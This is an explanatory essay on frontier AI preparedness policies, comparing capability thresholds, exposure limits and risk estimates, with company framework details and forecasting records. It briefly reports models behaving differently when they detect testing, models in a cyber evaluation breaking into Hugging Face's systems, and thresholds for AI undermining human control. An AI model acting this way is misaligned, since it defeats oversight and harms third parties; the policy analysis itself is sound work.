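# Designing frontier AI preparedness policies that limit exposure without relying on forecasts

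## What a preparedness policy decides, and what it needs to know

A frontier AI preparedness policy is a set of advance rules for building and releasing AI models that might be capable of serious harm. These harms range from help with a biological weapon to systems that escape human control. Companies write most of these policies for themselves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. It describes the usual policy as a series of if-then commitments, in which the company will apply stated protections if a model reaches a stated level of ability. A few governments have started to turn parts of this practice into law.

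A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Model weights are the numbers that training produces, which "capture what the model has learned" (*Beyond the Binary*, 2026). Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model and alter it.

California law defines frontier models by the compute used to train them. According to a law firm's summary, Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a frontier model is a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, including later fine-tuning. A regulator can check that figure, but it only roughly indicates how dangerous a model is. Bengio and colleagues note that developers now get better performance by letting a model compute for longer while someone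 is using it, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computation.

### Training, access and pace

The first decisions are whether to start a training run and whether to continue it. Pre-training, the stage in which a model learns its general knowledge, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developers then refine the model, alternating further training with tests. A developer could therefore pause and examine the model at many points during a run, though the money already spent cannot be recovered.

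The policy also decides who gets access to the model. The narrowest option is to limit it to the developer's own staff. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and that outsiders know little about how they make that choice. The developer can extend access to selected customers, and then to the public, who use the model through a website or other software while it stays on machines the developer controls. Access is widest when the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

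Publishing a model's weights is the standard example of an irreversible step, meaning one that is impossible or too burdensome to undo. A developer who hosts a model can reduce the number of users, switch off a feature or withdraw the model. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls publication "one-directional" because a developer who keeps the weights closed can still release them later, but can't withdraw them after release.

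A hosted release is not fully reversible either. Bengio and colleagues describe how a few models underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and how repairing those models after deployment disrupts the applications that depend on them. They also describe distillation, in which a developer trains a cheaper "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. This works even when the stronger model is closed. Withdrawing a model therefore becomes more disruptive as people come to rely on it, and other developers may already have copied some of its abilities through ordinary use.

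The remaining choice is how fast to release the model. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and makes a new decision before each one. The length of each step and the evidence needed to justify the next depend on what the developer expects to learn during the release.

### Three factors in expected harm

Safety engineers usually define risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) brings that definition into the debate about frontier AI, and Bengio and colleagues use the same one. It is good enough for ranking dangers, but it counts the number of people and systems exposed to a failure as part of severity, which obscures a factor that a developer controls more directly than almost anything else.

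Disaster researchers pull that part out. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, borrow their division into hazard, exposure and vulnerability. With a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, exposure is the people and buildings within its reach, and vulnerability is how defenceless they are. For an AI model one can write, as a first approximation:

expected harm = probability of failure or misuse × severity per unit exposed × exposure

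Severity here takes in vulnerability, since it measures how badly each exposed person or system fares.

A policy can act on probability, severity or exposure. Developers try to reduce the probability of harm when they filter dangerous material out of the training data or train a model to refuse certain requests. Stronger critical infrastructure lowers severity because the same attack does less damage. For exposure, Zanotti and colleagues give the example of a bridge that shows signs of structural failure. Closing the bridge keeps people off it without making it any stronger, though someone still has to judge that the signs justify the closure. Their other example shows how exposure can increase risk. The systems that recommend videos and products online do little harm to any one person, but they reach nearly every user of the largest platforms, so a mild hazard becomes a large risk.

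Multiplying the factors oversimplifies in two ways. First, the factors are not independent, since a model with more users is more likely to have a malicious one among them. Second, harm from misuse need not grow in proportion to the number of users. One competent attacker with the model's help in making a pathogen could hurt millions of people who never used the model, and a cap on users would help only if it kept that attacker out. Exposure therefore has to cover more than the number of users. It includes who can use a model, what the model can reach, at what scale and for how long.

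### Risk and severe uncertainty

The formula is simple to use if someone can supply the probability. The classic economic account of when nobody can is Knight's *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). Knight used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past records, as with insurance. He used "uncertainty" for situations so close to unique that nobody can form such a group. The release of a new kind of frontier model looks like uncertainty in this sense, because there is no large record of comparable releases. The broader term "severe uncertainty" covers any situation in which nobody can defend a probability distribution over the outcomes, or get the other parties to agree on one.

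Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that frontier AI is in an even worse position. As they read Knight, uncertainty means having a list of possible events without their odds, whereas with AI the list itself is incomplete. (Knight did briefly mention occurrences "so revolutionary and unexpected" that failing to foresee them hardly counts as an error of judgement.) A regulator who worries that a new drug will damage the liver does not know how often it will do so, but knows what liver damage is, how to detect it and roughly what it costs. Medicine needed more than a century to build the vocabulary and reporting systems that make such harms countable. Carpenter and colleagues still want numbers for AI, and propose that one team write detailed disaster scenarios and insurance underwriters price them.

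The practical implications of Knight's distinction between measurable and unmeasurable uncertainty are less clear than its fame suggests. Knight wrote that in a single isolated decision, people act the same way under either kind, because they turn their opinion into odds and act on those. He thought few decisions are isolated, but made an exception for a choice that stakes someone's whole fortune or life. A release that might end in catastrophe is about as close to that exception as public policy gets. Citing Knight is therefore not enough to justify removing probabilities from AI policy. A critic who wants to remove them also needs a rule for acting without odds and some reason to think that the rule works better than a guess.

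*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes two ways in which plans that assume accurate forecasts go wrong. Either the parties cannot agree on the assumptions and nothing happens, or they settle on a forecast and the plan fails when events depart from it. Legislation can rely on the same assumption. In the opening findings of *California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025), the care that developers owe is "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks", which offers little help with a risk that nobody foresaw.

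### Forecasting and measuring

Some of the information a preparedness policy needs is available now. An evaluation tests a model that already exists. For example, a developer might give the model hacking exercises or questions about laboratory work and record how it does. A forecast is a claim about a model that does not exist yet, or about what people will do with one that does. People who say that AI policy should not depend on prediction are often making the more modest proposal that it should depend on evaluations instead.

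A developer deciding whether to begin a training run cannot evaluate the new model, because it does not exist yet. The developer can extrapolate from earlier models, but Bengio and colleagues warn that some abilities appear unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the set-up. The developer is better placed when deciding on release, because it can examine the trained model, though its patience and competitive pressure limit how long it spends doing so.

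Test results before deployment do not reliably predict how a model will perform or what risk it will pose in real use, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the "evaluation gap". Models have also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to behave differently in the two. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons.

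One remedy is a safety margin. Ziosi and colleagues report that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, to allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do and for abilities that improve after the assessment. They find that companies often leave it out. Even with a margin, a developer has to judge how far the model's abilities will exceed its test results in order to set the margin's size. An evaluation means the developer no longer has to forecast what AI will be able to do in two years, but they still have to forecast what this model will do once millions of people have it.

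Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected in the meantime.

### A numerical case

A small invented case lets readers compare the competing methods on the same problem. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates from any real model.

A developer has a finished model and can offer it for two periods. In each period, the developer chooses e, the share of potential users who get access, from 0 to 1. The benefit is 100e per period. If the model has a serious fault, it also does harm of 1,000e per period; otherwise it does none. Nobody knows at the start whether the model has a fault. The developer will discover a fault by the end of period one if and only if e is at least 0.1 in that period. The developer then chooses e for period two, knowing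 whether a fault was found.

There are three choices for period one:

| Choice | e | Benefit in period one | Harm in period one if the fault exists | Would a fault show by the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release now | 1 | 100 | 1,000 | Yes |
| Release to a tenth first | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | Yes |
| No release | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Exposure is e, and severity is the loss of 1,000 per period that a faulty model causes when everyone has it. The probability of a fault is left out because the dispute is about how to proceed without an agreed figure for it.

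The case favors caution in some respects. Harm shrinks in proportion to e, which would not be true of a lone attacker with a pathogen. The developer can also go back to zero in period two, which would be impossible if it had published the weights.

The figure of 0.1 is the most doubtful. Zanotti and colleagues favour limiting who can use a general-purpose system at first, so that its developers can collect data and intervene early. But they acknowledge that some risks may appear only when a whole society uses the system, and that smaller, more controlled trials reveal less about those risks. If the true detection point were 0.5, a release to a tenth would pass without incident even if the model were flawed, and a careless developer would mistake the lack of incidents for evidence that the model was sound.

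There are at least five methods for choosing a row of the table. With capability thresholds, the developer tests the model for dangerous abilities and holds it back until the safeguards required at its capability level are in place. With risk estimates, the developer puts a number, however rough, on the chance of a fault and weighs the expected harm against the benefit. The real-options view, from finance, holds that the right to expand, pause or withdraw later has value in itself, and that a developer should give up some early benefit to keep it. Info-gap robustness starts with a best estimate and picks the choice that can tolerate the largest error in that estimate and still meet a minimum requirement. A fixed exposure limit caps e at the same level whatever anyone believes about the fault.

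## The case for capability thresholds

Most company policies tie their if-then commitments to capability thresholds. For example, a company might promise not to give outsiders access to a model that can guide a biology graduate through making a pathogen until filters block that kind of help. Anthropic published a policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months.

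Capability thresholds are attractive mainly because nobody has to predict when models will reach them. A company with a threshold for biological weapons does the same thing whether models reach it in 2027 or 2035. In explaining the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says it wrote the original to handle risks that did not yet exist but might emerge quickly. It therefore specified the next level of safeguards in detail and left the later ones mostly undefined, expecting to know more by the time they mattered.

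Thresholds also let a company delay burdensome safeguards until a model is capable enough to need them. Filters turn away some legitimate users, and tight security slows research, yet these measures reduce risk very little if the model can't do the dangerous thing at all. The company can also skip some hard questions, such as how many users are malicious, which hardly matters if the model can't give them dangerous help. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that its models' own limitations had so far given it confidence that they were safe to deploy.

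A rule written in advance can also bind the people who wrote it. By the time a model is finished, the company has spent the money to build it, a competitor may be about to release something similar, and staff have reasons to interpret an unfavorable test result leniently. Anthropic hoped that its policy would act as a "forcing function" by making safeguards a condition of launch. It also hoped that competitors would copy the policy, and that governments would have a clear reason to act when a model crossed a threshold. Governments seem more likely to respond to a demonstration of a specific capability than to a disputed probability.

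Under a threshold policy, the hypothetical developer with a possibly faulty model would use a test in place of the unknown probability of a fault, and would release the model fully if it passed. People who would never agree on that probability might still agree on the test.

### How the three frameworks work

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is at version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's framework dates from April 2025, and the company is replacing it. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company said that it needed an approach extending beyond the current framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way.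 In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described the new framework as work in progress. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out safeguards for research, internal use and external release. OpenAI does not appear to have published the rewrite itself by early December, so the 2025 text is still the one to read. (The company also has a separate document for legal compliance, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which leaves the older framework in use.)

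Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI and Google also have thresholds for cyberattacks. Google has an exploratory threshold for manipulation, and both Google and Anthropic have one for models that might undermine human control.

OpenAI uses two capability levels. A model at the High level makes an existing route to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and a model at the Critical level opens a route with no precedent. "Severe" here means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google defines a critical capability level as the smallest set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a path the company has identified. Version 3.1 of its framework added tracked capability levels, which are set lower to catch significant but not severe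 harm. Google has two so far, one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and one for stealth and awareness of the model's own situation.

The companies test their own models. OpenAI runs automated tests with pass marks it sets in advance, and can follow them with "deep dives" such as expert attacks or laboratory studies. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of senior staff, receives the results and recommends what to do. The company's leadership then decides, overseen by a board committee. At Google, an internal governance body decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. At Anthropic, in-house specialists draft a risk report, and the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer rule on it.

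Outsiders have a smaller part. OpenAI promises independent testing "when available and feasible". Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a model has crossed its automated-research threshold and the public risk report leaves out important information, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, asks for one. Who does the testing came into question in August 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) recounted a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, and OpenAI's reply that the team remained. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside organisations would evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring.

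A good test has to draw out everything the model can do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, lists this as a common aim of company policies. OpenAI, for instance, tests versions of its models that almost never refuse a request, and gives them the best available tools. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what people will later get the model to do.

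None of the three companies relies on a score alone to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google concedes that its assessments will often be partly subjective. Anthropic goes further and says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations it will base the decision on. It recommends that developers make a strong argument that a model is safe, but leaves open what evidence they should use.

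What happens when a model crosses a threshold differs more. OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified what adequate means. When a model at Google comes near a critical level, the company issues an alert and follows a response plan. Once the model reaches that level, Google assesses the remaining risk and supports the assessment with a safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For a model at a tracked level, Google does the risk assessment without the safety case.

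Anthropic lists two sets of measures for its capability thresholds. The first set is what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do. At the first biological threshold, it plans to keep its filters, access controls and security at least as strong as they are now. The second set is what Anthropic thinks the whole industry should do, and the company does not commit to meeting it alone. Anthropic also publishes a risk report every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold.

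Exposure already plays a small role in these rules. Google may skip the capability assessment for a low-risk release, such as giving a few trusted testers access, if its governance body accepts the remaining risk. It also considers the scale of a release when it assesses a model that has reached a threshold. This is the closest any of the three comes to the middle row of the invented case, release to a tenth of users, but Google treats scale as one of several considerations and sets no fixed limit on it.

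### Where forecasts come back

Setting a capability threshold requires a theory of how harm will happen. Google derives its critical levels from the "main foreseeable paths" to severe harm. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can identify a plausible causal route from that capability to disaster. A danger that nobody foresaw therefore has no threshold. The level at which a threshold is set is also a guess. A critic of the OpenAI framework wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the Critical threshold for cyberattacks "sounds extremely high". Less than seventeen months after publishing the framework, OpenAI announced that a model had met that threshold.

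The definition of Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research includes a forecast. One way to cross the threshold is for AI progress to run at twice the rate Anthropic would have expected without much help from AI. If models would ordinarily improve by a factor of nine in a year, counting both computing power and better algorithms, doubling the rate would mean two years' progress in one, or a factor of 81. To apply the rule, Anthropic has to estimate a baseline it can no longer observe, since its researchers already use AI. It must also judge whether the trend, if it continued, would probably lead to still faster acceleration.

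Forecasts return again in the gap between tests. A model that is safe today may not be safe after several more months of training and better tools, so the alarm has to go off early. As a rough formula:

alert level = critical level − (growth per month × months to the next test) − whatever the test misses

Suppose the critical level on an invented scale is 80. If models gain 3 points a month, the next test is six months away and tests understate ability by 5 points, the alert should go off at 57. If progress then doubles to 6 points a month, a model that scores just under 57 has a true ability of about 62 and will reach 98 by the next test, far past the critical level, without triggering the alert. The margin also has to cover the months it takes to build the safeguards. OpenAI deals with this by starting work on them once a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, which is a forecast.

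Anthropic ran into the problem early. Its first policy called for a margin covering a sixfold increase in scale. In the October 2024 revision, it admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that margin, according to its public history of the policy (Anthropic, 2026). Its methods could not give confident predictions, so it had used observation and "rough predictions". The same revision lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six to avoid rushed work, which is a sensible reason, but a longer interval means more growth to predict. Google says it may test more often, or move its alert levels, if the pace of progress makes its "safety buffer" too thin, but this still depends on someone noticing the change of pace in time.

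The hardest judgement is how much a given ability adds to real harm. Google's critical levels for weapons and cyberattacks refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". Expected harm depends on probability, which thresholds were supposed to make unnecessary. OpenAI asks whether a model gives a novice meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. A test can measure whether novices do better on laboratory tasks with the model, but not how many people want to make a weapon and lack only that help.

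The same problem applies to safeguards. OpenAI must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases a High model. The critic complained, in a version of the same review, that the framework isn't much of a commitment without a stated level of assurance, and that seems right. All three companies' policies also let them consider what competitors' models can already do, which requires them to estimate someone else's risk as well as their own. Anthropic makes this harder to do by requiring both its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the risk report if a comparison with competitors plays a major role in a decision to go ahead.

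### Biology tests and the "zone of ambiguity"

By February 2026, Anthropic's models could pass most of the biology tests that the company could run quickly, so it concluded that it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk from a given model was low. Passing the tests didn't show that the risk was high either, because being able to answer questions about pathogens doesn't mean being able to make one. Anthropic called this the "zone of ambiguity".

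Anthropic then supported an extensive wet-lab trial to observe what people could do with real biological materials, rather than guess. The results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. To apply an inconclusive result about an older model to a newer one, the company must still guess how much the newer model adds.

Anthropic put the relevant safeguards in place despite its uncertainty. It had also hoped that thresholds would persuade other companies and governments to act, but it reports that they mostly failed, and that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case." A government usually needs stronger evidence to impose costs on a whole industry than a company needs to take precautions itself.

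Anthropic handled its threshold for automated AI research similarly. In February 2026, it determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but conceded that confidently ruling this out was getting harder and relied on more subjective assessments than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, the previous model, so it didn't have to decide whether a model had crossed the threshold before writing the report.

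### Astra and the Critical cyber level

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, was at the Critical level for cyberattacks. A model meets that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than High.

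Before it knew whether Astra was at the Critical level, the company tightened the isolation of test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused work that did not yet meet the new controls. Its announcement gives no probability that Astra was at that level.

On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a public benchmark for turning known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI worried that some of the material had been in its training data. It therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra did far better than its predecessor, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it took control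 of a computer through a hardened browser, which only had to open a file. It also combined several flaws in an operating system to turn an ordinary user account into one with full control. OpenAI released Astra two days after the report, with limits on its most advanced cyber abilities (OpenAI, *Safety overview*, 2026).

The cyberattack tests went much better than the biology tests. Getting from doubt to a finding took only 25 days, mostly because a tester can run a cyberattack on a computer and see whether it works. Thresholds suit dangers that can be tested this directly. Some judgement was still needed, because the definition refers to "many" critical systems and the evidence OpenAI describes comes mainly from browser software and an operating system.

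The episode gives less support to the claim that thresholds bind a company in advance. In 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework before any model reached Critical, and the framework had no detailed standard for safeguards at that level. OpenAI therefore had to decide what safeguards Critical required in the same weeks it was preparing Astra for release. It then judged that its safeguards were sufficient. It reported, for example, that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber assistance, up from 59% for its predecessor. Further layers of protection backed up the refusals. Whether all these safeguards are enough depends on how many capable attackers will try to get past them and what they could do if they succeeded, and the threshold does not help estimate either.

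Testing itself can also be dangerous. That summer, other OpenAI models taking a cyberattack evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. If a policy adds protection only after test results come in, that protection is not in place during the test.

### Acting on "cannot rule out"

When their tests left them unsure, both companies treated the model as though it had crossed the threshold until they had good evidence that it had not. Bengio and colleagues reported that several developers did the same with biological risk in 2025. Google has written this rule into its definition of the tracked level for stealth, which a model reaches when Google "cannot rule out" that the model, without further protection, would significantly undermine human control.

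This rule already lets a developer act without estimating whether the chance of a crossing is 5% or 60%. The rule is justified because one mistake does much more harm than the other. In the invented case, holding back a sound model for a period loses 100 in benefit, while fully releasing a faulty one causes a net loss of 900. People who disagree about the odds could accept the rule because of that difference.

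Companies that rely on capability thresholds have accepted, at least in part, the main claim of those who want policy to depend less on probabilities, which is that a company can act sensibly while in doubt about a model's capabilities. The two sides still disagree about how much doubt is enough to justify acting. No test can prove that a model lacks an ability, because someone may later find a better way to draw it out. "Ruled out" therefore has to mean "unlikely enough to ignore", and a company that uses the phrase is making a rough probability judgement without writing it down.

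The rule also becomes less useful as models improve. Once every new model passes the quick tests, they all fall on the cautious side of the threshold, which no longer distinguishes between them. The decision then depends on whether the safeguards are good enough. Anthropic's move to regular risk reports and OpenAI's interest in safety cases both fit this pattern, because a company needs such reports or safety cases once it can no longer argue that its models are too weak to be dangerous.

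### Whether thresholds produced safeguards

Defenders can reply that thresholds are meant to get protections built, and that this has happened. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models. These are meant to stop people with modest resources and expertise from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. They include classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. Anthropic credits its policy with pushing it to develop the classifiers, and says the whole ASL-3 standard proved feasible at a reasonable cost. Some other companies have since adopted similar classifiers.

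The timing supports this account. Anthropic published its plans for the safeguards in October 2024, seven months before it needed them. The plans already included screening questions and answers, tiered access for vetted partners, and procedures for responding quickly when someone found a way round the filters. Without a written requirement, that work would have had to compete with everything else the company wanted to ship. Anthropic might have done it anyway, and the only detailed account of its motives is its own. Still, the threshold seems to have been useful as a deadline, even though the measurement behind it was never clear-cut. A company could get some of that benefit from any firm requirement fixed in advance, including one unrelated to capability.

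But the requirement was less firm than it looked. In the same month that Anthropic activated the safeguards, it revised the accompanying security standard. The standard had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it had to withstand, and the revision extended that exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general and to any insider compromised by a state. Anthropic called the change minor, and it may have been a reasonable reading of what the company could achieve, but Anthropic changed the requirement just as the company had to meet it.

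ASL-3 was also a level of protection that one company could reach by itself. For the levels above it, Anthropic cites a RAND report on protecting model weights, which describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. A threshold lets a company delay a safeguard, but doesn't ensure that the safeguard will be available when it's needed. If a model crosses the threshold before then, the company has to stop or change its rule. Anthropic changed its rule in February 2026, before any model had reached those higher levels, and gave up its promise to pause unilaterally.

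## The case for estimating risk

People who favor risk estimates want a company that has "ruled out" a danger to write down, before it acts, how likely the danger still is and how much harm it could cause.

The main argument for estimating risk is that a release decision assumes something about the odds whether or not anyone estimates them. Suppose the developer in the invented case wants the best result on average. If it releases the model to everyone at once, it is acting as though the chance of a fault is below 10%, the break-even probability for those numbers, though it may never have thought about that figure. If the developer doesn't state its estimate, a colleague who believes the chance is 30% can't dispute it, and nobody can check a year later whether the developer tends to be too optimistic.

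An exposure limit set without estimating the chance of a fault can also be much too tight or too loose. Suppose a regulator caps access at a tenth of users in both periods. If the chance of a fault is 0.1%, the cap gives up about 180 in benefit to avoid less than 1 in expected harm. If the chance is 50%, the cap is too loose, because even the small release loses 35 on average, while not releasing loses nothing. Even a rough estimate would help, since a regulator who knew only that the chance was under 1% would know that the cap was too tight.

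### Risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on how much estimated risk a company or regulator will accept. For example, the limit could be that a model must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) was the first full treatment of the idea for frontier models.

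Older industries have numerical limits on risk. In US aviation, the chance of a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should be no more than one in a billion per hour of flight. The UK's nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. Many industries use a pair of limits like this. An operator whose risk falls between the two has to keep reducing it until the next improvement would cost grossly more than it is worth.

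Koessler and colleagues think risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they refer directly to harm. Risk thresholds also measure different dangers in the same units. A company that sets its biological and cyber capability thresholds separately may accept far more risk from one than from the other without noticing. Koessler and colleagues observed that companies mostly asked whether a capability could lead to disaster and paid less attention to how likely that was. A threshold set this way can be too strict if something else makes disaster unlikely, such as a lack of attackers who want to use the capability.

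Even so, they recommend that companies base release decisions mainly on capability thresholds rather than risk thresholds. A company would choose an acceptable level of risk, work out roughly which capabilities would exceed it, and set the capability thresholds there. They prefer this because risk estimates are still unreliable. There are few past incidents to learn from, and the relevant knowledge is divided between developers, who understand the models, and governments, who know more about the attackers. A company that must keep its estimated risk below a set level also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. They suggest splitting a risk into stages and giving each assessor only one, which makes it harder for anyone to manipulate the total estimate.

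Even if people agreed on the odds, they would still have to decide how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues found that limits in other industries and countries range from one in a million to one in 100 billion per year for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A regulator also has to choose a baseline for measuring risk. If each company counts only the risk it adds to a world in which its competitors release similar models, they can all excuse reckless releases by pointing to one another.

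### How a risk model works

A quantitative risk model breaks a harm into parts that people can estimate separately. For cyberattacks, a simple version is:

expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

An attacker has to get through several steps, so the chance of success is itself a product of the chances of getting through each one. Suppose 50 criminal groups each make four attempts a year, an attack has five steps, and each step works half the time. About 3% of attempts succeed. If each successful attack causes $2 million in damage, the expected damage is $12.5 million a year. If AI raises the success rate of every step from 50% to 60%, the expected damage rises to about $31 million a year.

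Errors multiply in the same way. Experts who overestimate every step by a fifth will report that two-and-a-half-fold increase even if AI has changed nothing. If their errors are independent, some will cancel out, but experts who read the same papers and worry about the same incidents are likely to err in the same direction.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a way to estimate the quantities in a risk model. Analysts pair each quantity with an indicator, such as a benchmark score, and experts estimate the quantity at several levels of that indicator. Testing a new AI model then gives an estimate of its risk. To reduce overconfidence, the experts investigate, discuss, estimate and then combine their answers. The nuclear industry also relies on expert judgement where it lacks data.

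*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method. It starts from a baseline risk without AI and estimates how that risk changes with a model's performance on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench and BountyBench. Some of the estimates come from human experts and others from language models that play experts with different backgrounds. A computer then draws many samples from the linked probabilities, so the result is a range. The analysis separates the effects of more successful attacks, more frequent attacks and a wider choice of targets, which helps in choosing safeguards. For example, a cap on each account's activity does more against frequent attacks than against one skilled intruder.

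The method is weakest where it maps benchmark results to attacks. Nobody has yet checked these mappings against a long record of AI-assisted crime, and agreement between the human and the simulated experts can't replace that check, since both draw on much the same literature. The method also becomes less informative when models reach the top of a benchmark, as Astra did.

For biology, the Forecasting Research Institute published a simpler exercise, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). It asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology and 22 superforecasters (people with excellent records in forecasting competitions) to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% when the experts assumed that an AI model could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory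 troubleshooting, and fell to 0.4% when they also assumed safeguards on closed models and mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders.

Taken at face value, the rise of 1.2 percentage points means at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, and the two safeguards would prevent most of them. A capability threshold doesn't allow this kind of comparison. But these figures are median opinions, which don't show how much individuals disagreed.

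The experts also predicted when models would reach this capability, and most said after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model reached it in April 2025, so a policy that waited for the forecast date would have been at least five years late. The experts' conditional estimate was that the risk is about five times higher if models have the capability. A policy based on that estimate would not have depended on the date, and neither would a capability threshold.

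### The forecasting record

The largest test of such forecasts is the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which began in 2022. The 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, first made predictions alone, then argued in teams and revised them. Some questions would resolve within a few years and others only in 2100.

The institute scored the early questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025). Superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall, but both badly underestimated AI progress. On four questions about AI benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts in the relevant field 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The median superforecaster had expected this in 2035, and the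 median expert in 2030.

Four questions are a small sample, and forecasters probably missed all four for the same reason, that language models improved faster than they expected. The error still matters for preparedness, because a forecast that underestimates the speed of progress leads to safeguards that arrive too late. Forecasters can now correct for it because they wrote their numbers down, but they would have to forecast how large the correction should be.

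Estimates of catastrophe are much harder to correct. In the same tournament, the median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave it 3%. Accuracy on the early questions did not predict which participants were more worried, so we cannot use the scores to choose between these estimates.

Discussion has not closed the gap either. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the institute brought together 22 people, chosen because they disagreed, who spent weeks examining each other's reasons. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's 0.12%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, found a median estimate of 5% for outcomes as bad as extinction. Between 38% and 51% of respondents,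 depending on the wording, gave at least 10%.

### Whether catastrophe probabilities belong in policy

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that there is no reliable basis for estimating the chance of human extinction from AI. Insurers can count past cases, but AI has never caused an extinction. Astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but no comparable theory covers AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting estimates as feelings expressed as numbers.

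They add that a good record on ordinary questions is weak evidence of skill with very rare events, and the way forecasts are scored supports this. The usual measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and its absence as 0. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 1%. A forecaster who says 1% will have an average score of 0.0099. One who says 0.1%, understating the danger tenfold, will average 0.00998, which is less than 1% worse. It would take thousands of comparable questions to tell the two forecasters apart, but human extinction can happen only once.

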